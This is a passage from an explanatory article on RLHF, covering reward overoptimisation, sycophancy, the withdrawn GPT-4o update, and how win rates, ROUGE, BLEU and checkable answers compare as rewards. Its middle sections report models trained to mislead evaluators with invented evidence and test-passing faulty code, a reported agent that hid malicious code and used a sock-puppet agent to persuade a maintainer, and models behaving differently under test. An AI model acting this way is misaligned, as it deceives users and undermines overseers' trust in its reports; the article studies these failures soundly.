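where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K passes log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimisation. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The data grew 500-fold over that range, but √log M grew by only 40%. A curve based on √log M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward.

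For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues also used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training policies. PPO uses KL divergence much less efficiently, so developers can't simply set its KL limit at log M.

All these experiments use a model as the judge. A gold reward model may share some errors with the reward models trained on its labels, which would make the damage look smaller than it would to human judges. Gao and colleagues also point out that their design leaves out the second gap, since it treats the gold model's choices as correct by definition.

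### A fault hidden by fluent text

Fluency is a poor check on either gap. A sign error by Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy to write what labellers would rate worst, yet its text still sounded natural. OpenAI explains that reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, which is easy to spot. The same bug also reversed the KL penalty, so the two reversals presumably cancelled out in the penalty term, which still kept the policy close to ordinary language.

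A policy can write ordinary language that labellers still hate. This policy would have passed a test of grammar or coherence, but a labeller reading a few samples during the run would have caught the fault at once.

### When labellers accept wrong answers

Length is the mildest form of the second gap, because a longer response is sometimes better. Stiennon and colleagues' policies produced longer summaries than the fine-tuned models, and length accounted for about a third of the larger policy's advantage over its fine-tuned counterpart. After an adjustment for length, labellers still preferred that policy's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time. Most of the improvement was therefore real, at least by the labellers' standards.

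Persuasive errors are more serious. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then judged whether the outputs were correct, without knowing whether they came from a model before or after RLHF.

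For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the problem's two simplest tests. Their evaluators checked programs in much the same way, with an average of 2.4 simple tests each.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
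|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. On questions with the specific reward model, evaluators did worse than a coin toss. After RLHF, the models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

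The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the result. But they had only three minutes for each question, too little time to properly read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to patient experts. Its direction is harder to dismiss, because Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. The resulting models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than the training algorithm.

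### Rewarding agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a bias in the labels can become a larger bias in the policy. If labellers tend to favour agreeable answers, the reward model scores those answers higher. Optimisation then makes the policy more likely to produce them, especially when β, the strength of the KL penalty, is small.

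Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and every agreeing response scores half a point higher than every correction. The optimal policy agrees 29% of the time with β at 1 and 65% of the time with β at 0.25, although the labellers' bias is the same in both cases. A model that almost never agrees at the start will change much less.

A majority of labellers favouring agreement isn't always enough to make the reward favour it too. The overall direction depends on the average log-odds, across pairs, that labellers prefer the agreeing response. If 55% of labellers prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but 99% prefer the correction in the tenth, the average is negative and the reward favours correction overall. Under strong optimisation, however, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can still push the policy towards agreement.

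Shapira and colleagues looked for this bias in public reward models. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, had a model write 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, so the same process can make a model more honest where corrections score higher. A model trained by PPO was also more sycophantic than its fine-tuned counterpart. Because the errors were planted, the percentages don't show how often agreement would score higher in ordinary conversations.

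### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

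OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem, in an early assessment, to several changes in the update that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of these changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so the ratings are a plausible but unproven cause.

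OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the sycophantic model from going out. Automated tests generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because users liked the model. More ratings of the same kind would probably have supported the same decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against OpenAI's own written specification, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy.

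### Remedies for each gap

Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty worked no better than early stopping in their experiments. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, although they warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. Both remedies need somebody to find the right stopping point, which labellers can do by comparing outputs from several stages of training. Neither remedy removes a bias in the labels. In the sycophancy example above, even a very strong penalty would leave the policy agreeing with the false claim slightly more than 20% of the time.

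New comparisons let the reward model learn from the responses the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds b × d × log k to the gold reward. With a at 1 and b at 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 in a single round, and covering the same distance in two rounds would add 0.94. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. Ziegler and colleagues' mixed results with continuous collection suggest that the gain depends on the task. Labellers' mistakes also carry over into the new labels.

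An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. This should reduce errors peculiar to one model, but it won't remove a preference for length or agreement that all the models learned from the same comparisons. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles helped, though according to the title of one, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

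Length correction has a similar limit, because it blocks only one of the shortcuts to a high reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, adding a length correction to the training objective changed the win rate at a given KL divergence but didn't stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

Shapira and colleagues propose a comparable correction for sycophancy, subtracting points when a response agrees with a false claim. In the example above, subtracting half a point would keep the rate of agreement at 20%. They calculate the smallest penalty that prevents agreement from increasing but don't train a policy with it. They cite earlier work in which a simpler penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. Any such method needs a program that detects agreement reliably, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's errors too.

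The best evidence on the second gap supports changing what people can check. Wen and colleagues' models misled people much less when the reward was based on true correctness, but many requests have no reference answer to check against. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process, giving more weight to expert testers and allowing concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when user trials look good.

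### How far the remedies can go

Some researchers regard parts of the problem as manageable. Shapira and colleagues call reducing sycophancy "relatively straightforward" once a reliable detector exists, but think it is harder to do without losing the other benefits of RLHF. Gao and colleagues' curves could also help, because a developer who can predict the peak can stop near it. However, Gao and colleagues expected their formulas might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward, which theirs could not.

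Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work behind RLHF, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, called RLHF a temporary fix because it rewards a model for high scores instead of teaching it to want to help. Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a UK government safety evaluation. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, then hid what it had done and used a second agent posing as a user to win over the code's maintainer.

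The example shows an agent deceiving a human reviewer to complete a task, but not that RLHF caused the deception. Christiano's other point, reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), is more relevant to the checks described above. He warns that models can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want. If so, even a test with known answers may reveal little about how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being checked.

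In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward exploits to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

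## Judging the trained model, and the direct comparison with ROUGE

A policy can raise its reward without writing better responses. Developers therefore usually judge the finished model by having people compare its responses with another model's, or with human-written text, on prompts left out of training.

### Win rates and who decides them

The win rate is the share of comparisons that the model wins. In a blind comparison, the judges don't know who or what wrote each response, so a preference for human writing or for the newest model can't affect the result. With 500 comparisons, a win rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 4 points.

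A win rate also depends on the opponent. Stiennon and colleagues compared each model's summaries with the Reddit authors' own. Ouyang and colleagues compared most models with their largest supervised fine-tuned model, because it performed near the middle of the group. A shared opponent allows a rough indirect comparison of two models. If one model beats the human-written summaries 61% of the time and another beats them 43%, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the first would beat the second 67% of the time.

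Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on prompts from customers who had contributed no training prompts. Those customers had been writing for an early InstructGPT, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the test on prompts written for GPT-3 and got similar results. A separate group of labellers who had supplied no training data also favoured InstructGPT. However, none of the labellers had written the test prompts, so they had to guess what the customers wanted.

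Win rates, like the comparisons they are based on, don't measure how much better the winning response is. Suppose a new model writes slightly smoother answers to 60% of prompts but makes serious factual errors on the other 40%. It wins 60% of comparisons, yet most users would be better off with the old model. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm using only such comparisons can reliably identify the model people prefer overall. Ratings recover some of the missing information. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rate each response from 1 to 7 and mark specific faults, such as made-up content.

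### Adjusting for length

Labellers tend to choose longer summaries, so a model can win comparisons partly by writing more. To estimate how much this matters, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula to their labellers' choices:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ preferred to } B)}{P(B \text{ preferred to } A)} = q_A - q_B + c\,\log\frac{\text{length of } A}{\text{length of } B}$$

q_A and q_B are the quality of the models that wrote the two summaries, and c measures the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and gives a win rate adjusted for length. For example, if c is 1.25 and a model's summaries are all 20% longer than those they are compared with, the adjustment lowers a 70% win rate to 65%. This can be too harsh, since a longer summary may win because it covers more of the post.

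The later paper *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) asked labellers to account for length themselves, by judging how good a summary was for its number of words. This avoids fitting a formula, but it relies on labellers to make the correction consistently.

Adjusting for length can change which summaries score higher. Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained RLHF model on news articles, where its summaries averaged 175 characters and were rated 5.25 out of 7 on average. The human-written summaries averaged 314 characters and were rated 5.54. OpenAI reported that the model's summaries were better after accounting for length. By the project's own estimates of how ratings rise with length, the model would score about 6.5 at 314 characters, well above the human-written summaries. At 175 characters, however, the human-written summaries would score about 5.35, slightly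 above the model. The estimate favouring the model is less reliable because its news summaries were almost never near 314 characters long.

### AI judges

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a language model as the judge. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, used GPT-4o to compare model-written summaries of 500 Reddit posts with human-written ones. Their instructions asked for a summary of no more than two or three sentences and included a worked example, which should limit any preference for longer summaries. They still warn that GPT-4o's biases may have affected the results.

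AI judges are known to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and text from their own model family. Researchers can swap the order of the two responses and use a judge from a different family, but they still need to check its verdicts against people's. If people have judged a sample of the same pairs, the true win rate w can be estimated from the judge's win rate:

$$w = \frac{\text{judge's win rate} - f}{s - f}$$

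In this formula, s is how often the judge picks the new model when people also prefer it, and f is how often it picks the new model when people prefer the old one. Suppose the judge's win rate for the new model is 60%, s is 90% and f is 35%. The corrected win rate is 45%, so people prefer the old model. This judge would agree with people on about 76% of pairs, more often than Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another. A judge that usually agrees with people can therefore still pick the wrong model overall if most of its errors favour the same one.

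The correction works only if s and f stay the same for the models being tested. They may change when a new model writes differently from the models in the sample, and ROUGE has the same weakness.

### How well ROUGE predicts labellers' choices

Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE and their reward models on pairs of summaries of the same post. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model with the same settings, so no method could do well just by telling which model was better. The table shows how often each method picked the summary a labeller preferred, compared with 50% for guessing.

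| Method | Reddit, fine-tuned model | Reddit, RLHF model | News, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |

ROUGE was slightly better than guessing at predicting which of the fine-tuned model's summaries labellers preferred, and no better than guessing for the RLHF model's summaries. Choosing the longer summary worked at least as well as ROUGE in every comparison. The reward model agreed with labellers about as often as they agreed with each other, with a difference of no more than about two percentage points in any comparison.

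The RLHF model's summaries were harder for everyone to judge, probably because they were more alike in quality, and this explains part of ROUGE's decline. On the fine-tuned model's summaries, ROUGE's score was about a third of the way from chance to the rate at which two labellers agreed. The same proportion on the RLHF model's summaries would have given a score of 53%. ROUGE scored 3.5 points lower, but that difference is within the margin of error, mainly because the rate of agreement between labellers is uncertain by about 6 points. The data clearly show that ROUGE was no better than guessing on the RLHF model's summaries, but they don't show that it declined more than the harder comparisons would explain.

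ROUGE also ranked whole models wrongly on Reddit posts. With the settings used for the human evaluations, the RLHF models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the fine-tuned models, although labellers strongly preferred the RLHF models' summaries. On news, the ROUGE ranking matched human judgements, placing the RLHF models above models fine-tuned on the same Reddit data.

### ROUGE as the target

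Even a weak predictor could be a useful target if it gave its highest scores to good summaries. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with best-of-n sampling. They generated up to 2,048 summaries of each post with their smaller fine-tuned model, then selected the highest-scoring one according to ROUGE and according to each of three reward models.

Selecting summaries by ROUGE stopped improving quality sooner, and at a much lower win rate, than selecting by any of the reward models. Beyond that point, stronger selection by ROUGE also lowered quality faster. Computing ROUGE requires a human-written summary of each post, so this method is useful for testing ROUGE but not for summarising new posts.

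The experiment tested selection rather than training, but Böhm, Gao and colleagues had already compared the two kinds of reward in training, in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019). They used crowd workers' ratings of 2,500 news summaries, five for each of 500 articles. They turned each article and summary into numbers with a pretrained language model, which they left unchanged, and trained a small network to predict from these numbers which of two summaries had the higher rating.

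The reward model's scores correlated at 0.53 with the ratings on summaries it hadn't trained on, compared with about 0.3 for ROUGE. ROUGE's correlation was higher than the 0.03 to 0.08 that Kryściński and colleagues found on similar articles, possibly because one of the five summaries of each article was the reference text, which gets a perfect ROUGE score. Böhm and colleagues also tested how well each score predicted which summaries were good, defined as those rated highly and ranked in the top two for their article. About 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-L scored as good met this definition, compared with 56% for the reward model.

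They then took an existing summariser that picks sentences from an article and rewrites them. They used each reward in turn to train the part that picks sentences, and left the rewriting part unchanged. Three people rated the resulting summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3.

| Reward | ROUGE-L | Average rating | Articles where it was rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
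| Learned from ratings | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

The difference in ratings is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0057), but with 20 articles its size is uncertain. Repetition probably accounts for some of it, since six of the ROUGE-trained system's summaries repeated themselves and only two of the other system's did. One summary from the system trained on the learned reward said Mayweather promised to be on time, when the article said Pacquiao did. The system made this error while rewriting sentences, and the learned reward only changed how it picks them.

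### When the reference text is the weaker one

ROUGE gives its highest score to an exact copy of the reference text, but such a copy can only tie when compared with the reference, which is a win rate of 50%. While a model writes much worse than its references, making its output more like them usually improves it. Once the model writes better than they do, resemblance no longer measures quality, because some of the differences are improvements.

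The post about a first date at the beach shows how this happens. Only the RLHF model's summary mentions that this is a first date. But it and the fine-tuned model's summary each match 11 of the 21 words in the author's own summary, so both have a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.52. Replacing the RLHF model's "nervous and excited" with the author's exaggerated "terrified" would make the summary less accurate but raise its recall to 0.57.

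The reference summaries, written by Reddit authors, were often weak. Labellers gave a perfect overall rating to 23% of them, compared with 20% of the larger fine-tuned model's summaries and 45% of the larger RLHF model's. The fine-tuned model had therefore come close to the quality of the texts it imitated, so further imitation could improve it only slightly.

Reference summaries for news articles have a different problem. They are highlights from news websites, often written for someone who has already read the headline. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which labellers had rated the article's first three sentences at least three points above the reference. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information missing from the article.

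Better reference texts can raise the limit on imitation. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), researchers used written human comments to improve a model's summaries, then fine-tuned a model on the improved versions. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, against 44% for a model fine-tuned on the original versions. Each figure has a margin of 5 points, so the gain is uncertain, but we would expect one if the quality of the examples limits imitation.

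### Was it a fair comparison?

The reward model had advantages over ROUGE. Stiennon and colleagues trained it on choices by the same group of labellers whose choices it later had to predict. Its training data also included more than 8,600 pairs in which both summaries came from earlier RLHF policies, so it had learned from text much like that in the test. ROUGE compared each summary with a single reference of 24 to 48 tokens, which a Reddit user had written in whatever style they liked.

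The reward model's advantage over ROUGE doesn't come entirely from learning the habits of particular labellers. On summaries from the smaller fine-tuned model, the reward model agreed with the researchers' own choices 78% of the time, compared with 59% for ROUGE. This evidence is limited, because the researchers had trained the labellers to judge summaries the way they themselves did. Böhm and colleagues' experiment provides stronger evidence, because the people who rated the final summaries were not the crowd workers whose ratings had trained the reward model.

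The reward model's lead over ROUGE doesn't depend on training on similar text. It had trained only on summaries of Reddit posts, yet it agreed with labellers on news summaries 66.5% of the time, against 55.2% for ROUGE. ROUGE came closer to the reward model when at least three labellers judged the same pair of news summaries, matching their majority choice 75% of the time, against 80% for the reward model. Only about 40 pairs had enough labels, which is too few to show whether ROUGE does much better when the human verdict is more reliable.

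None of these experiments computed ROUGE with several carefully written references for each text. Kryściński and colleagues found that using ten references per article didn't improve ROUGE's agreement with human judgments, which suggests that adding more references would not have closed the gap. Replacing poor references with good ones might have helped more, but paying people to write them would give up ROUGE's main advantage, its low cost.

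### The overall results

Labellers preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The figure for the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model was about 70%, or 65% after the adjustment for length. Its summaries were more accurate and coherent than those of the fine-tuned model of the same size, but the largest improvement was in how much of the post's important information they covered.

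InstructGPT produced similar gains on a much wider range of tasks. Labellers preferred the largest version to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with examples of instructions being followed. Two of the researchers had competed to write the best such opening, with an hour each, so this was a reasonable attempt to get good answers from GPT-3 without training it further. Labellers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

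These figures measure supervised fine-tuning and RLHF together. Comparing InstructGPT with the largest model that had only supervised fine-tuning better shows what RLHF added, and InstructGPT won 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Despite the extra data, these models won only 27% and 30% of comparisons with the same supervised model, which had learned from about 13,000 prompts that reflected what customers asked for.

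InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the response should contain only information from the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found invented content in 41% of GPT-3's responses and 21% of InstructGPT's. The results published with OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), show that supervised fine-tuning was responsible for the drop, although the announcement presents it as a benefit of training on human feedback.

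| | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with invented content | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The announcement's figure for InstructGPT is slightly lower than the paper's, but by either figure the model invented content more than twice as often after reinforcement learning as before it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, supervised fine-tuning didn't help, but reinforcement learning doubled the score. RLHF therefore made the model less truthful in one sense and more truthful in another, which a single win rate wouldn't show.

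### The same budget spent on demonstrations

Neither project shows that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations. Labellers spent thousands of hours on comparisons for Stiennon and colleagues, whose supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free. Some of the RLHF models' lead could therefore come from the extra human work. For a fair test, labellers would have had to spend as many hours writing good demonstrations, which Stiennon and colleagues decided would cost too much.

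*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* tested RLHF against supervised fine-tuning with the same total number of labels. The same trained labellers wrote summaries of book passages as demonstrations and compared summaries written by a 6-billion-parameter model. RLHF with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it did significantly better than fine-tuning on 20,000 demonstrations. Each comparison also took a third as long as a demonstration, so the 20,000 demonstrations took about 50% more labelling time than the mixed data. This is good evidence that comparisons become a better use of labellers' time once a model has learned the basics from demonstrations, though it comes from one task and one size of model.

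Reinforcement learning had a larger advantage on a simpler task. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) trained a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Reinforcement learning with a reward model outperformed supervised training that used five times as much data. It is much easier to judge whether a review sounds positive than whether a summary is good, so the ratio probably wouldn't hold for harder tasks.

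Raghavendra and colleagues tested budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples on four tasks, using models with up to 8 billion parameters. Below about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, using mostly comparisons worked better. For summaries, general helpfulness and school mathematics, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. The researchers estimate that a human-written demonstration costs one to two times as much as a comparison, so measuring budgets in examples doesn't unfairly favor comparisons.

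Their results are less conclusive for the original question. They trained with DPO instead of PPO, and their demonstrations for summarising were again summaries written by the Reddit posters themselves. GPT-4o also judged the summaries, so the size of the advantage depends on how closely its judgments match people's.

Demonstrations can also help train the reward model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that pairs each demonstration with a response from the fine-tuned model and treats the demonstration as the preferred response. A reward model trained on both these pairs and ordinary comparisons scored higher on a benchmark than one trained on the comparisons alone, although it also had more training data.

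## Choosing between human preferences, reference texts and checkable answers

ROUGE did worse than a reward model on Reddit summaries, but it had only one short reference per post. *BLEUBERI*, by Chang and colleagues, tested BLEU on ordinary chatbot requests, using references from strong chatbots. BLEU did nearly as well as a modern reward model. This is the strongest evidence that learned rewards have not made overlap scores obsolete.

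### BLEU with better references

The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two chatbots' responses to their own prompt and choose the better one. The researchers had several models write a reference answer to each of 889 prompts, then checked how often each method picked the response the user had chosen.

| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |
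| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Choosing the longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model | 60.9% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, but the detailed results give 77.6%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the gap between BLEU and the smaller reward model could be due to chance.

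One user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The preferred response shares the number 6.1 and the two language headings with the reference, and scores 0.18 on BLEU, against 0.10 for the other response. Overlap can therefore detect correct facts and formatting when the reference gets both right. It does poorly on mathematics, where "1/2" and "0.5" are the same answer but share no words.

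The length of the reference also matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's references were 1.6 times as long as the responses, and a single one gave over 72% agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks higher on Chatbot Arena, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the responses, and a single one gave 69.5%.

This was an easier test than the one ROUGE failed in 2020, because Chatbot Arena pairs responses from different chatbots, often of unequal quality, instead of two from the same model. *RECOM* (2026) compares five models' answers to Reddit questions with the replies people wrote, usually more than a dozen per question. BLEU and ROUGE reliably distinguished real answers from randomly matched ones. But the five models' single-word BLEU scores ranged only from 21.1% to 22.6%, and the top-ranked model changed with the version of the scores used.

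### Training on BLEU

*BLEUBERI* then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. The researchers selected 5,000 prompts from a pool of 50,000, choosing those on which the model's first attempts had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote slightly under half of the references in the pool, and chatbots wrote the rest. The table gives averages over four chatbot benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
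|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

On the largest Qwen model, training with BLEU as the reward scored within 1.3 points of training with the reward model, averaged across four benchmarks. Nearly all of the gap comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, where the reward model led by 76.8 to 70.8. The two were less than a point apart on each of the other three benchmarks. Random rewards raised the average by only one point, so the gain from BLEU depended on the scores themselves.

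The case for using BLEU as a reward is weaker against supervised fine-tuning (SFT) than against a reward model. One pass of SFT through 5,000 examples makes far fewer updates than GRPO does. When both methods ran for 1,250 steps, SFT on the same references did as well as GRPO with the reward model on the larger Qwen model, and better than GRPO with either reward on the smaller one. A developer who has good references could therefore run SFT for longer instead of using BLEU as a reward. The best argument for the BLEU reward is that, on two of three sets of factual questions, the BLEU-trained model's answers scored higher for factual accuracy than those of the models trained by SFT or with a reward model.

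Results with BLEU also depended heavily on the training data. In runs with 1,000 prompts, training on the hardest prompts gave an average score of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random prompts and 33.4 for the easiest, which was worse than no training. With Gemini's references the average was 34.6, barely above the starting point. Those references averaged about 670 tokens, longer than the policy's 512-token output limit.

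Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good as that of the model trained with a reward model in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so the second judge preferred the other model's response outright in 47.5% of pairs. This is weak evidence that the two models are equal, but it is some evidence against a collapse like the one Paulus and colleagues saw with ROUGE-L.

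Human preferences may also have entered through the references. Developers trained ChatGPT and Claude on human feedback, so a policy that learns to resemble these models' answers may pick up some of what labellers liked. If so, BLEU replaced the reward model at this stage but still relied on human comparisons collected earlier. Training on human-written references alone would help show how much this matters.

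### Later tests of the BLEU reward

Two other groups found a larger gap. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 prompts with several different rewards. Training with BLEU raised the average over five benchmarks from 11.6 to 31.6. Training with a reward model raised it to 37.3, and supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts raised it to 36.3. They chose their prompts at random, which had lowered the BLEU-trained model's score by 4.6 points in *BLEUBERI*'s own test, so this probably explains part of the larger gap. Their reward model was also newer and topped the RewardBench ranking at the time.

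In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) compared the published BLEU-trained models with their own models, trained with a reward model. Their main models reason at length before answering, which makes the comparison unfair to the BLEU-trained models, but they also trained versions that answer directly. The table shows the models that started from Qwen2.5-7B. WildBench scores range from −100 to 100 here, and the others from 0 to 100.

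| Reward | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Creative writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −6.5 | 29.5 | 12.8 | 42.8 | 19.7 |
| Reward model, direct answers | 13.4 | 48.4 | 8.8 | 50.7 | 30.3 |
| Reward model, with reasoning | 22.2 | 54.0 | 10.8 | 54.0 | 35.3 |

The paper gives an average of 30.2 for the model that reasons, but that model's four scores average 35.3. The reward model leads by more than 10 points even without reasoning, although BLEU does better on Arena-Hard v2. The two groups trained on different prompts, so the models differ in more than the reward. Jiang and colleagues' test is better controlled and shows a gap of about 6 points. In both controlled tests, imitating the references for long enough worked about as well as BLEU or better.

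Jiang and colleagues' own method keeps the references but ignores most of their words. A chatbot lists the key points of each reference and picks a few keywords for each point, about 15% of the text. The reward for content is the longest common subsequence of those keywords, much like ROUGE-L restricted to keywords. The chatbot also writes short programs to check length and formatting. Training with this reward scored 39.8, ahead of the reward model and of supervised fine-tuning on ten times as many examples (38.5). These results come from the method's inventors, but they suggest that BLEU's main weakness is giving every word equal weight, and that comparing a response with a reference can still work well.

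### Answers a program can check

A response to a mathematics problem with a known answer can be scored without human judgment or comparison with a reference text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a response 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For code, the check is whether the program passes a set of tests. The reward depends only on the result, so the policy can use any method that produces a correct answer.

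Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 mathematics problems, which raised its score from 81.8% to 86.2% on GSM8K and from 61.2% to 68.0% on 500 problems from MATH. Such gains need a control to show whether they come from the reward, which is why Choshen and colleagues tried a constant reward. When Jiang and colleagues trained the same model on chat prompts with random rewards, its MATH score still rose from 54.0% to 59.7%. *BLEUBERI* cites earlier work in which random rewards improved Qwen's mathematics models but not Llama or OLMo models.

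Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.1-8B is therefore easier to interpret. They took a version of the model that reasons before answering and trained it for 120 steps on mathematics problems scored by an answer check, on chat prompts scored by a reward model, or on alternating batches of the two. They kept only problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so that the responses in a group would rarely all get the same score.

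| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Both, alternating | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |

The answer check improved mathematics and had no effect on chat, while the reward model improved chat and had no effect on mathematics. Alternating between the two rewards kept almost all of the gain in mathematics and much of the gain in chat. That run had only half as many chat batches as the chat-only run, so its lower chat scores don't show that the two rewards conflict.

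Programs can also check whether a response follows some instructions, such as "do not use commas". Reward models are bad at this. After training with a reward model, Bhaskar and colleagues' Llama model without reasoning scored 36.8% on IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions, down from 50.5%. They attribute the drop to this weakness in the reward model.

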